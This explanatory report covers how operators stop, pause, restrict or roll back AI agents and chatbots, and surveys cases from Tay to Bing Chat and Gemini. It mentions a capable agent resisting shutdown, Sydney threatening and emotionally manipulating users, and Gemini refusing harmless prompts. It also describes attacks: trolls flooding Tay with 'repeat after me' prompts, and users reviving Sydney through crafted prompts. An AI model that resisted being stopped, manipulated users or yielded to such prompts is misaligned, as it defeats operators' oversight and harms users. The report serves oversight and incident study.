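# Kill switches and pause buttons for deployed AI agents

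## What does it mean to switch off an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record, sending an email or paying out money, and ordinary software carries them out. A kill switch stops the agent immediately, whatever it is doing. A pause button halts the agent but saves its progress so that work can resume. The operator, which is the organisation that runs the agent, may need one of these controls when the agent starts to do harm, but often needs something milder than either.

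The idea of a kill switch comes from industry. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where automatic systems halt a process once conditions become hazardous. Writers have applied the phrase to AI for about ten years. The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses it as another name for a "red button", which researchers at DeepMind and Oxford University were designing to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruption. According to *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), members of the European Parliament passed a resolution in January 2017 asking for EU rules on robots, including kill switches.

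Much of the later publicity for the phrase "kill switch" came from an agreement about withholding dangerous models. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary safety commitments by 16 AI companies. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, used the phrase for a policy of halting development of models that pass certain risk thresholds, and SecurityWeek reported that companies would have to "hit the kill switch". In the text archived by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those levels. This could arguably cover a model already in service, since the companies also promised to assess risks throughout a system's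 life, but the text contains no procedure for halting one. By 2026 the phrase was being used for running systems. Feldgoise and colleagues describe American proposals to require switches that could interrupt an AI system's operation during an incident.

### The agent loop

An AI agent consists of a model and an agent program, together with the tools and accounts they can use. The model is a trained network that produces text. It "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The agent program is ordinary software that calls the model, executes the actions the model requests and feeds back the results.

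They work in a loop:

1. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, meaning named operations with a description of the details each one needs.
2. The model replies with plain text or with a structured request, which consists of a tool's name and the values to use.
3. If the reply contains a request, the program runs the operation. It usually needs a credential for this: a password, key or token that lets it use an account or service.
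4. The program sends the whole exchange back to the model with the result added.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model replies without requesting a tool.

OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, describes the same round trip and advises developers to assume that one reply may contain several requests. A halt can therefore come when the program has executed two requests and three are still waiting.

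In *The Law of Stop*, a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) explains that a model that is supposed to send an email only outputs a request, and the program that holds the mail account sends the email. Likewise, a model's objection to being shut down has no effect unless a program acts on it. Because that program is conventional software, an operator can stop it by conventional means, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

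However, the company that supplies the model, its provider, may run some tools on its own servers. Anthropic does this for web search and code execution. A single request from the operator's program can set off several searches before any reply comes back, and a check in that program cannot act between them. The provider does limit how many rounds of tool use can run this way. When the model reaches the limit, the server returns unfinished work, and the operator's program must send the conversation back for the work to continue.

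### One refund from start to finish

OpenAI's examples of what a developer might let a model request include refunds for lost orders. An online shop might run an agent to handle these refunds. In this example, the agent program has five tools, which let it look up an order, check the courier's tracking page, submit a refund, mark an order as refunded, and email the customer. It holds credentials for the order database, the payment service and the mail account.

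A customer writes that a €60 lamp never arrived. The program passes the message to the model, which replies with a request to look up the order. The program queries the database and returns the result, which shows that one lamp was dispatched nine days ago. The model requests the tracking record, and the program fetches it. The courier has listed the parcel as lost. So far no money has moved and no record has changed.

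Next the model requests a refund. The program supplies the order number, as OpenAI recommends for details the software already has, and uses its key to call the payment service, which accepts the instruction and returns a reference number. The model then requests the change to the order record, and after that the email. The program carries out both. Finally the model outputs a line of plain text with no request, and the loop ends.

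The effects of stopping an agent depend on when it stops. If an agent handling refunds for a shop stops while a refund request is still only text in its memory, the customer waits longer but the shop loses no money. If it stops a second later, after the payment service has accepted the instruction but before the order record changes, the money is on its way while the shop's database still shows the order as unrefunded. A clerk who picks up the case, or the agent itself after a restart, may well refund the customer again. Engineers call such requested, queued or half-completed actions in-flight work.

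### Six kinds of stop

Suppose the shop changes the agent's written instructions on a Friday, and the model begins to request refunds for parcels that did arrive. Forty conversations are open. TechTarget, a trade publication, gives a support agent that issues refunds outside policy as one example of when to use a kill switch. The shop has several ways to respond.

| Kind of stop | What it does | In the refund case |
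| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill switch | Ends the agent's operation at once, whatever it is doing | All forty conversations break off, some perhaps between payment and record |
| Pause | Halts the agent and keeps its state, so that work can resume | Each conversation freezes at its current step |
| Drain | Refuses new work and lets work already begun finish or reach a safe point | New customers go to staff while the forty open cases run on |
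| Restriction | Removes a function, a group of users or a volume of use, and leaves the rest running | The agent still answers questions about tracking but can no longer submit refunds |
| Rollback | Replaces the running version with an earlier one | The shop restores Thursday's instructions |
| Withdrawal | Takes the whole system out of service by decision of the operator or provider | The shop closes the agent and staff handle every claim |

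The right choice depends on what has gone wrong. A drain avoids interrupting customers and suits planned maintenance, but here it would let the faulty agent finish its work. If all forty open claims are bad and each is worth €60, the shop would lose €2,400. A rollback helps only if the new version introduced the fault. It would do nothing if the courier's tracking page had started to return wrong data. Restriction looks like the best first move for this shop, since all the harm comes through one tool. More generally, Feldgoise and colleagues say that broader interventions tend to cause more collateral disruption.

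Everyday usage is looser than the table's. TechTarget uses "kill switch" to cover hard stops, temporary suspensions of a single session, and circuit breakers, which automatically halt an agent when it passes a limit, such as a spending cap. It also uses "rollback" for undoing an agent's changes to files and databases, which differs from restoring an earlier version of the agent. Restoring Thursday's instructions will prevent the next bad refund, but it will not recover the money the agent sent out on Friday.

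### Stop categories on machines

Machine builders sorted out a similar confusion long ago. The IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), known by its number as IEC 60204-1, is the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines too large to carry by hand while they work. It has three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* sets out:

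- Category 0 removes power at once from the actuators, the parts that move the machine. The stop is uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Robot arms illustrate the difference. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, in a category 0 stop every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may swerve off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stands still.

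Much of this carries over to software. Killing the agent program and revoking its credentials at the same time resembles category 0. A drain followed by revocation resembles category 1, and a pause that leaves the credentials valid resembles category 2. The rules about when to use each category carry over too. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's reference page, category 2 should not be used to shut down in the event of danger. The reason seems to apply equally to agents, since a paused refund program still has the key to the payment service, and a single mistaken "resume" would restart it. A shop that pauses its agent in an emergency should probably revoke the key too.

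The separate standard for emergency stops has another rule worth borrowing. As summarised in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the stop command stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset only permits a restart, which takes a separate action. Resetting a stopped agent would likewise not be enough to return it to service.

The analogy fails because an agent's actions can take effect after its power is cut. A motor needs current for as long as it turns, so cutting the current soon stops it. A refund needs the agent only to submit it. The payment service then processes the refund on its own computers, so unplugging all the shop's servers would not recall the money. Perez makes the general point that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

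An agent has no single power supply to cut. Its work is spread over the model, the tool connections, the server and outside services, and halting one of these can leave activity running at another. A controlled stop is also harder to plan. Engineers can calculate where a robot arm on a fixed path will come to rest, but an agent's model picks each step only after it receives the result of the last one. Letting the agent finish will therefore take an unknown amount of time unless the operator writes an end point into the program. Unlike a conveyor belt, a sufficiently capable agent may also act to avoid being stopped, as Perez warns.

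### Safe state

A controlled stop ends in what safety engineers call a safe state, in which the halted system causes no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. This state is much harder to reach for some machines than for others, as Perez illustrates with an escalator and a chemical plant.

An escalator's safe state is standing still. Anyone can see the danger and anyone may press the red button with little risk, though a sudden halt can throw riders off their feet. Some escalators therefore have a second, gentler "glide stop" for ordinary use, which on Washington's metro brought the steps to rest within 60 inches. The harder problem is getting somebody to press the button. In February 2026 a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later.

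In a chemical plant, by contrast, the stop itself can cause an accident. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so if an operator simply cuts the power, the reaction may run out of control or toxic gas may escape. Engineers therefore set the order of shutdown in advance, and qualified operators follow it from written procedures. As a backup, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. If that system fails, relief valves and physical containment provide further protection.

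The refund agent can stop safely during most of each conversation, such as while it reads an order or checks the tracking page. The risk comes in the short interval between the payment and the change to the order record, when stopping could leave a refund paid but unrecorded. A reasonable safe state for the agent would meet three conditions: no valid credential can move money, every refund that the payment service has accepted either matches an order record or is on a list for a clerk, and every customer with an open claim has been told that a person will reply. Revoking the payment key meets the first condition within moments. The other two require a procedure that someone has to write before an incident.

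Switching off some other agents is more like shutting down the plant. If an agent is killed halfway through moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one, the company could be left with two partial copies and no complete one, with sales staff already entering orders in both.

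## Which early chatbots were taken offline, and what happened?

The first AI systems that companies publicly had to take offline were chatbots, and most could do far less than the refund agent. They wrote replies, and Microsoft's Tay also posted to a public Twitter account, but none could move money. This made them technically easy to switch off, but their operators differed widely in how quickly they acted, how much they switched off, and whether the system stayed off.

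### Tay's first sixteen hours

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Tay had the persona of a teenage girl, and Microsoft meant it to chat with people aged 18 to 24 and learn from what they wrote. Microsoft had already run a similar bot, XiaoIce, in China for 18 months, and XiaoIce had 40 million users. *Clippy's Back* (Bass, 2016) quotes a forecast by Lili Cheng, who ran the research lab behind Tay: "Tay is going to offend somebody."

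It took a few hours. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures, someone posted a link to Tay on 4chan, a message board notorious for trolling, and urged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Many of them wrote "repeat after me", which made Tay repeat whatever came next.

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) traced many, but not all, of the nastiest posts to this kind of copying. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied, without anyone dictating the words, that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Disabling the repeat function would have prevented much of the harm, but Tay could still have written offensive posts of its own.

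By the time Tay signed off, just past midnight, it had posted more than 96,000 times. That averages 100 posts a minute over about 16 hours, so Microsoft could not have had people read each one before it appeared. It isn't clear when the company first noticed the problem. In a profile of Cheng on its website, Microsoft says she woke up to find that one of her chatbots had "gone rogue", but others on the team may have noticed sooner.

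The Washington Post inferred in *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) that Tay's team, which included editorial staff, had started to correct the bot before taking it down. Users had spent part of the day trying to get Tay to endorse Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. At some point Tay began to answer questions about it with nearly identical lines, such as "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly."

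It seems plausible that Microsoft's team added Tay's Gamergate line after launch, though Microsoft did not confirm it. Tay also had canned answers on some sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, so the team could have prepared the line before launch. But Tay had apparently agreed with Gamergate earlier the same day, which makes a late edit more likely. If the team did step in, it first tried restricting Tay one topic at a time, while users could still move on to any other topic.

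Tay's last post that night read "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx", with no mention of a fault. Microsoft later said it had "taken Tay offline" and was "making adjustments", according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Neither statement identified who had given the order.

Microsoft seems to have started deleting Tay's offensive posts after it halted the bot. The Verge reported that the deletions began on the morning of 24 March, hours after Tay signed off, and the Gervais post disappeared that morning while the Washington Post's reporter was writing about it. Some of the worst posts therefore stayed up overnight, and people had taken screenshots by the time they were removed. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* adds that Microsoft blocked users who had provoked Tay.

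### Microsoft's explanation

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in a blog post on 25 March. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Vanian (2016) points out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not explain the oversight. Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

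Outsiders thought Microsoft had missed a fairly obvious safeguard. MIT Technology Review cites the AI expert Azeem Azhar, who argued that Tay should have had filters from the start that made it refuse to respond to words like "Holocaust" or give a stock reply. Tay's canned answers about Eric Garner suggest that Microsoft had such a filter but applied it to too few subjects.

Lee also drew a contrast with XiaoIce, which had run in China without a comparable scandal. Vanian suggests this was because XiaoIce learned from conversations on a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have shut down trolls. If so, Microsoft could learn little from XiaoIce's 18 months of good behaviour in China about how a similar bot would behave on Twitter, because it had hardly tested the technology against hostile users.

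### The accidental restart

On the morning of 30 March, six days after the halt, Tay started posting again. Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016) describes how Tay sent a post to its own account, replied to it instantly, and then replied to the reply. Nearly every message read "You are too fast, please take a rest...", which looks like a stock response meant to slow down users who wrote too often.

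Because the posts mentioned Tay's own username, they appeared in the feeds of its followers, who by then numbered more than 200,000. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, says that Tay posted the line several times per second. Russell Thomas, a security data scientist, counted over 4,200 posts in 15 minutes, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy*. That is nearly five a second, or almost three times Tay's average rate on its first day. Some people unfollowed the account but kept seeing the posts until they blocked it.

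Tay's posts this time were mostly harmless nonsense, apart from a few swear words and a boast about smoking cannabis in front of the police. Then the posting stopped and Microsoft made the account private, which hid the posts from everyone except existing followers. Microsoft also appears to have started deleting posts again. ZDNet watched the account's total fall from 100,000 to 98,900.

Microsoft said that Tay remained offline for adjustments and had been "inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period" during testing, according to a statement reproduced in Bolton's *TayTweets* (2016). The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016) also reports that the account came back on by accident while the company was fixing the earlier problems.

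The statement does not specify which setting was wrong. But a program needs a valid credential to post from a Twitter account, so the version under test must have had one for Tay's real account, with its real followers. Microsoft had stopped the bot the week before without removing its access to the account. If it had revoked the credential or tested Tay on a dummy account, only engineers would have seen the 4,200 messages. The rule that resetting a machine's emergency stop may permit a restart but must never cause one addresses the same danger.

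That same day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was due to present "conversation as a platform", his plan for a world full of helpful bots, to 5,000 software developers in San Francisco. Bass reported that Microsoft still intended to release Tay again once it could make the bot safe, but the company never did.

### Zo, the successor

Microsoft tried again in December 2016 with a chatbot called Zo, which it launched only on Kik. Fortune (2016) found it unclear why Microsoft had chosen a single messaging app, but the choice meant that a fault would have reached far fewer people than on Twitter. Microsoft later extended Zo to other services.

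Zo also avoided sensitive subjects much more strictly. It refused to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah even when a user mentioned them neutrally, though it would talk about Christianity. Critics found these restrictions biased, and they did not work reliably. In July 2017, during an exchange about healthcare, Zo told a reporter that the Qur'an was violent. Microsoft kept Zo in service for two more years.

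Microsoft withdrew Zo without urgency, one service at a time, over about six months in 2019. Zo stopped posting on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook on 1 March and stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik on 7 March. It stopped chatting on Facebook and some Samsung phones on 19 July, and on GroupMe on 7 September.

Years later, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI. Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, likewise credits the failure with preparing Microsoft for its partnership with OpenAI. Scott said this the week Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, so he had a good reason to present Tay as a lesson learned. Microsoft had to restrict the Bing chatbot too within days.

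### BabyQ and XiaoBing

XiaoIce's clean record ended in 2017. That March, the Chinese internet company Tencent added the chatbots XiaoBing and BabyQ to its messaging service, QQ. XiaoBing is XiaoIce under another spelling of its Chinese name, and BabyQ came from the Beijing company Turing Robot. That summer, users began to share screenshots of politically awkward replies. When asked whether it loved the Communist Party, BabyQ answered no. XiaoBing told a user that its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's, was to go to America.

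Tencent removed both bots by early August. It said the bots came from independent companies and were offline for adjustments, but it didn't give a reason. The political motive is therefore an inference, but the screenshots and the censorship that Chinese internet companies work under strongly support it.

Tencent decided to withdraw BabyQ, but it could remove the bot only from its own platform, QQ. BabyQ was still running on the website of its developer, Turing Robot, where Reuters tried it a few days later. When the reporter asked about the Communist Party, the bot now suggested changing the subject. It also dodged questions about Taiwan and about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident and Nobel laureate who had died in custody weeks before. Somebody had evidently changed BabyQ's answers there without taking it offline.

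An operator may also take a chatbot offline for reasons that have little to do with safety. BabyQ's reply about the party, for example, harmed no user. A stop control works equally well whether the operator wants to protect the public or please a government.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The bot played a 20-year-old university student, and about 750,000 people chatted with it in under three weeks. Some of them tried to draw it into sexual conversations. Others published replies in which it expressed disgust at lesbians and made hostile remarks about Black and disabled people. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service on 11 January 2021.

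By then a second problem had emerged, which proved more serious legally. Luda sounded natural because Scatter Lab had built it from real conversations. These came from the company's app Science of Love, where people submitted their private KakaoTalk messages for an analysis of how much a partner liked them. The other people in those conversations had never used the app or agreed to have their messages used for a chatbot. Luda's users noticed that it sometimes produced what looked like real names and addresses.

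In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $93,000. The commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people to develop its chatbot Luda. Scatter Lab had relied on a line in its privacy policy about developing new services, but the commission did not consider this consent to use the messages for Luda.

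Suspending Luda stopped the offensive replies at once, but the messages stayed on Scatter Lab's computers, as did the model the company had trained on them. In January, Scatter Lab said separately that it would destroy both the database of conversations and the model.

Luda returned in October 2022 on Nutty, Scatter Lab's own messaging app. The first version had chosen its replies from sentences that real people had written. The new one generated its own sentences, which made it less likely to repeat somebody's address word for word. Of the chatbots here that operators withdrew after a scandal, Luda is the clearest example of one fully returning to service under the same name. Its return took 21 months and required a substantially different system.

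### Galactica

On 15 November 2022 Meta put a demonstration of Galactica online. Galactica was a language model for science, trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other reference works, that could supposedly summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. Scientists quickly found that it also wrote confident nonsense, including a widely shared article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried it on subjects he knew. He found answers that were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative, which he called dangerous.

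Meta took the Galactica demonstration down on 17 November, after between two and three days online. The team said it had decided to "pause" the demonstration in response to feedback. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that it was no longer possible to have fun by casually misusing Galactica, and asked the critics whether they were happy.

Meta withdrew only the website. It had published the model itself, and it left the files available to researchers. Anyone who had downloaded them could go on generating articles about bears in space, and Meta could not stop those copies. Taking down the website did remove the easiest way for people without technical skill to use the model, and most of the casual misuse probably happened there.

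### Tessa

Since February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had offered a chatbot called Tessa that took users through a programme on body image. In March 2023 NEDA told the staff of its telephone and chat helpline, who had just voted to unionise, that the helpline would close on 1 June. It planned to offer Tessa among its remaining services, though it denied that a chatbot could replace the helpline.

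On 29 May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had suffered from an eating disorder, wrote on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she needed. Diet plans commonly include such advice, but it is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats these disorders, got similar replies and published screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down the next day.

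The researchers who designed Tessa were baffled, because they had given it a fixed set of replies and it should not have been able to generate new ones. Cass, the company that ran the software for NEDA, had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Cass said its contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had consulted the charity.

If the new feature caused the fault, rolling back to the scripted version might have been enough. But NEDA did not know on 30 May what had gone wrong, and it could hardly leave the bot running while it found out. The human helpline was due to close two days later, so people seeking help lost both the chatbot and the helpline staff in the same week.

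### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a general chatbot that could search the internet, to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, three months before Galactica. Over the following weekend, journalists and other users published replies in which the bot called Mark Zuckerberg creepy and manipulative, claimed that Donald Trump was still president, and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Unlike with Galactica, Meta chose to keep the bot online.

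Meta left the bot online. Joelle Pineau, who led the company's fundamental AI research, responded on 8 August that the offensive replies were painful to see but that public demonstrations were necessary to make such systems more robust. She reported that users had flagged 0.11 per cent of the bot's replies as inappropriate, or about one in 900, though they may not have flagged every inappropriate reply. Before starting a conversation, users also had to acknowledge that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements.

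It is unclear why Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online but withdrew Galactica. Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as an experiment in conversation and Galactica as a tool for scientists, so errors did more to undermine Galactica's purpose. Galactica's critics also included many of the researchers Meta hoped would use it. Both differences could explain the decisions, but two cases are too few to separate their effects.

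### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot had the longest delay of these cases. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in 2023 to answer questions from business owners, as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together online. It was built on Microsoft's cloud platform. In 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot and found that it was telling people to break the law. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot* reports that it advised landlords on discriminating against tenants with Section 8 housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips.

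The city kept the chatbot running. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). Adams defended the decision by saying that improvements would turn the chatbot into the best one (TechRadar, *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business*). That is a reasonable argument for fixing a system, but a weaker one for letting the public rely on it in the meantime, particularly on an official website, where shopkeepers have good reason to trust what it says.

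City officials had known about the risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024) describes a recorded panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said. In the same recording, a contractor praised Kim's office for treating concerns as problems to work through and "not as a means to slow things down".

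An election led to the chatbot's removal. Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor on 1 January 2026 and faced a $12 billion budget gap. Later that month he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited its cost, around half a million dollars, as an example of his predecessor's waste. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported on 30 January that the city had not yet set a date for taking it down. VICE describes the bot as already gone, so the exact removal date is uncertain. The decision to remove it came about 22 months after the reports of its illegal advice.

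Mamdani said that the money could not close a gap of that size. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) treated the chatbot mainly as a symbol in his case against Adams. The chatbot accounted for a small part of spending on the whole MyCity system, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* put at $100 million so far. The audit concluded that the project was poorly managed. The chatbot might well still be online if the budget had been in surplus or Adams had won another term.

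### The cases compared

| System | Time in service | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | Aftermath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, first run (2016) | About 16 hours | Racist and abusive posts | Microsoft | Posting and chat | Accidental restart six days later |
| Tay, restart (2016) | About 15 minutes | Loop of repeated posts | Microsoft | Posting; account made private | Tay never returned; Zo replaced it |
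| BabyQ and XiaoBing (2017) | Over four months | Screenshots of political replies | Tencent, the platform | Access through QQ | BabyQ stayed on its developer's site with evasive answers |
| Lee Luda (2020–21) | Under three weeks | Hateful replies, then privacy complaints | Scatter Lab | The whole service | Privacy penalty; relaunch in October 2022 |
| Galactica (2022) | Two to three days | False scientific text | Meta | The public website | Model files stayed available |
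| Tessa (2022–23) | About 15 months | Dieting advice | NEDA | The whole chatbot | Human helpline was closing the same week |
| BlenderBot 3 (2022) | Continued after the complaints | Offensive and false replies | Meta | Nothing at the time | Meta went on collecting feedback |
| MyCity (2023–26) | Over two years | Illegal advice in 2024; budget gap in 2026 | Mayor Mamdani | The whole chatbot | Became an example of waste in the budget debate |

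In nearly every row, users, journalists or outside experts made the fault public before the operator acted. Faults that operators catch early and fix quietly never become news stories, so a list of famous failures will include few of these successes. The list is therefore weak evidence that operators do not monitor their own systems, and a poor basis for estimating how quickly companies act. Systematic collections of incidents, which a later section examines, are a better basis, though they also have gaps.

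The table suggests that time in service is a poor measure of how promptly an operator responds. Tessa ran for 15 months and Galactica for less than three days, yet NEDA acted within about a day of the first public complaint, at least as fast as Meta. The cases don't show that private companies respond faster than governments, because MyCity is the only government system here and Meta also chose to keep BlenderBot 3 running.

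Even a single case shows that a problem is possible. Tay came back online by accident after it was stopped, BabyQ was removed from one service but stayed available on another, and other people still had copies of Galactica's model after its website closed. An operator planning a stop today should check for all three problems, even if they turn out to be rare.

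## When was restricting or rolling back a chatbot enough?

Withdrawing a whole chatbot makes little sense when millions of people rely on it and only one part is at fault. Since 2023, several large operators have instead restricted or rolled back the faulty part and left the rest running. Most of these measures seem to have done what the operator needed, although the published evidence is often limited.

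### Bing Chat's turn limit

Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and users soon discovered its internal code name, Sydney. Within days people were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In the most famous conversation, which lasted two hours, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife.

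GeekWire noted that Microsoft had already commented on such episodes the night before Roose's column appeared. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft traced the trouble to "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. At that point Microsoft was only considering a button that would let users start afresh.

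Two days later, Microsoft began requiring users to start a new topic after five turns, and the program cleared the old conversation. Microsoft defined a turn as one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the change to 17 February, ten days after the launch.

The cap works because a chatbot's program, like an agent's, sends the model the whole conversation each time. By the fifteenth question, the model's input includes fourteen earlier exchanges. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so if several of those replies were hostile or lovesick, the next one probably will be too. A cap of five turns limits the input to at most four earlier exchanges, after which a user who has been provoking the bot must start over with an empty conversation.

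The daily limit did much less to reduce this drift. A user could still fit ten full sessions into fifty turns, each starting from an empty conversation. The limit mainly reduced how many attempts a determined user could make.

The cap also cut short many harmless conversations. Microsoft defended it by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages make about 25 turns, so the second figure leaves out conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the cap would also have interrupted. Many users complained that the chatbot had become useless.

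Microsoft began to loosen the cap within days. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the company's promise to "bring back longer chats" responsibly. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* reports that when Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100, it also stopped counting ordinary Bing searches towards it. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* describes a fault that briefly returned the session cap from eight turns to six.

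| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | OnMSFT |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 | Windows Central |
| Late February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

Microsoft never published a count of bad replies before and after the cap, so the evidence that it worked is indirect. By mid-March a session could reach 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble started, and by June it could reach 30. If the cap alone had been preventing the bad replies seen in February, they should have returned as the limit rose. But Microsoft had meanwhile told the model to end conversations about its own feelings, and had let users choose between precise, balanced and creative tones.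 The cap probably gave Microsoft time to make these changes.

Microsoft wrote in a follow-up post that it would not typically see such long sessions in internal testing, which helps explain why it missed the fault. The turn limit did not stop all of Sydney's bad behaviour, because some of it did not need a long conversation. Some users could still bring the persona back with specially written prompts, and a turn limit cannot prevent a fault that occurs within a single turn.

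### Switching off one function

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer looking for a missing parcel, got the delivery firm DPD's British support chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how useless DPD was. His screenshots spread widely on X. DPD said that the error had followed a system update the day before and that it had immediately disabled the AI element of the chat. Customers could still reach staff by telephone and WhatsApp.

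By DPD's account, the fault lasted about a day. The company had used AI in the chat for years, so it could perhaps have gone back to the version before the update. Switching the AI off was quicker and caused little disruption, because customers had several other ways to get help. DPD published no details of the fault, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update caused it or whether it already existed and no customer had gone looking for it.

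The next month, users of Google's Gemini app began to share historically absurd images it had generated, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. The app had been able to generate images of people for about three weeks. Google first promised to fix the feature, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. It then stopped the app from generating any images of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

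The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which suits a request for football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

Google disabled much more than the requests that had this fault. A request for a picture of someone walking a dog, which had worked as intended, stopped working too. But the company could hardly have listed every request for which a varied group of people would be wrong, whereas it could block all images of people at once. The app's text answers stayed available, and so did Search, which Raghavan described as a separate product.

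The pause stopped the embarrassing pictures, but repairing the function took much longer. Google began to let users generate images of people again in late August 2024, about six months after the pause, starting with paying subscribers. In the meantime, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised staff better launch procedures and more testing, according to a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

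Google rolled back another AI feature in the summer of 2026, this time faster. On 30 July it announced an image generator inside Google Earth that could draw imaginary buildings and landscapes on real places. Combs (2026) reports in *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* that Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, used it to insert a nonexistent nuclear reactor into a satellite image. Google removed the feature the next day. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* that it was available for less than a day.

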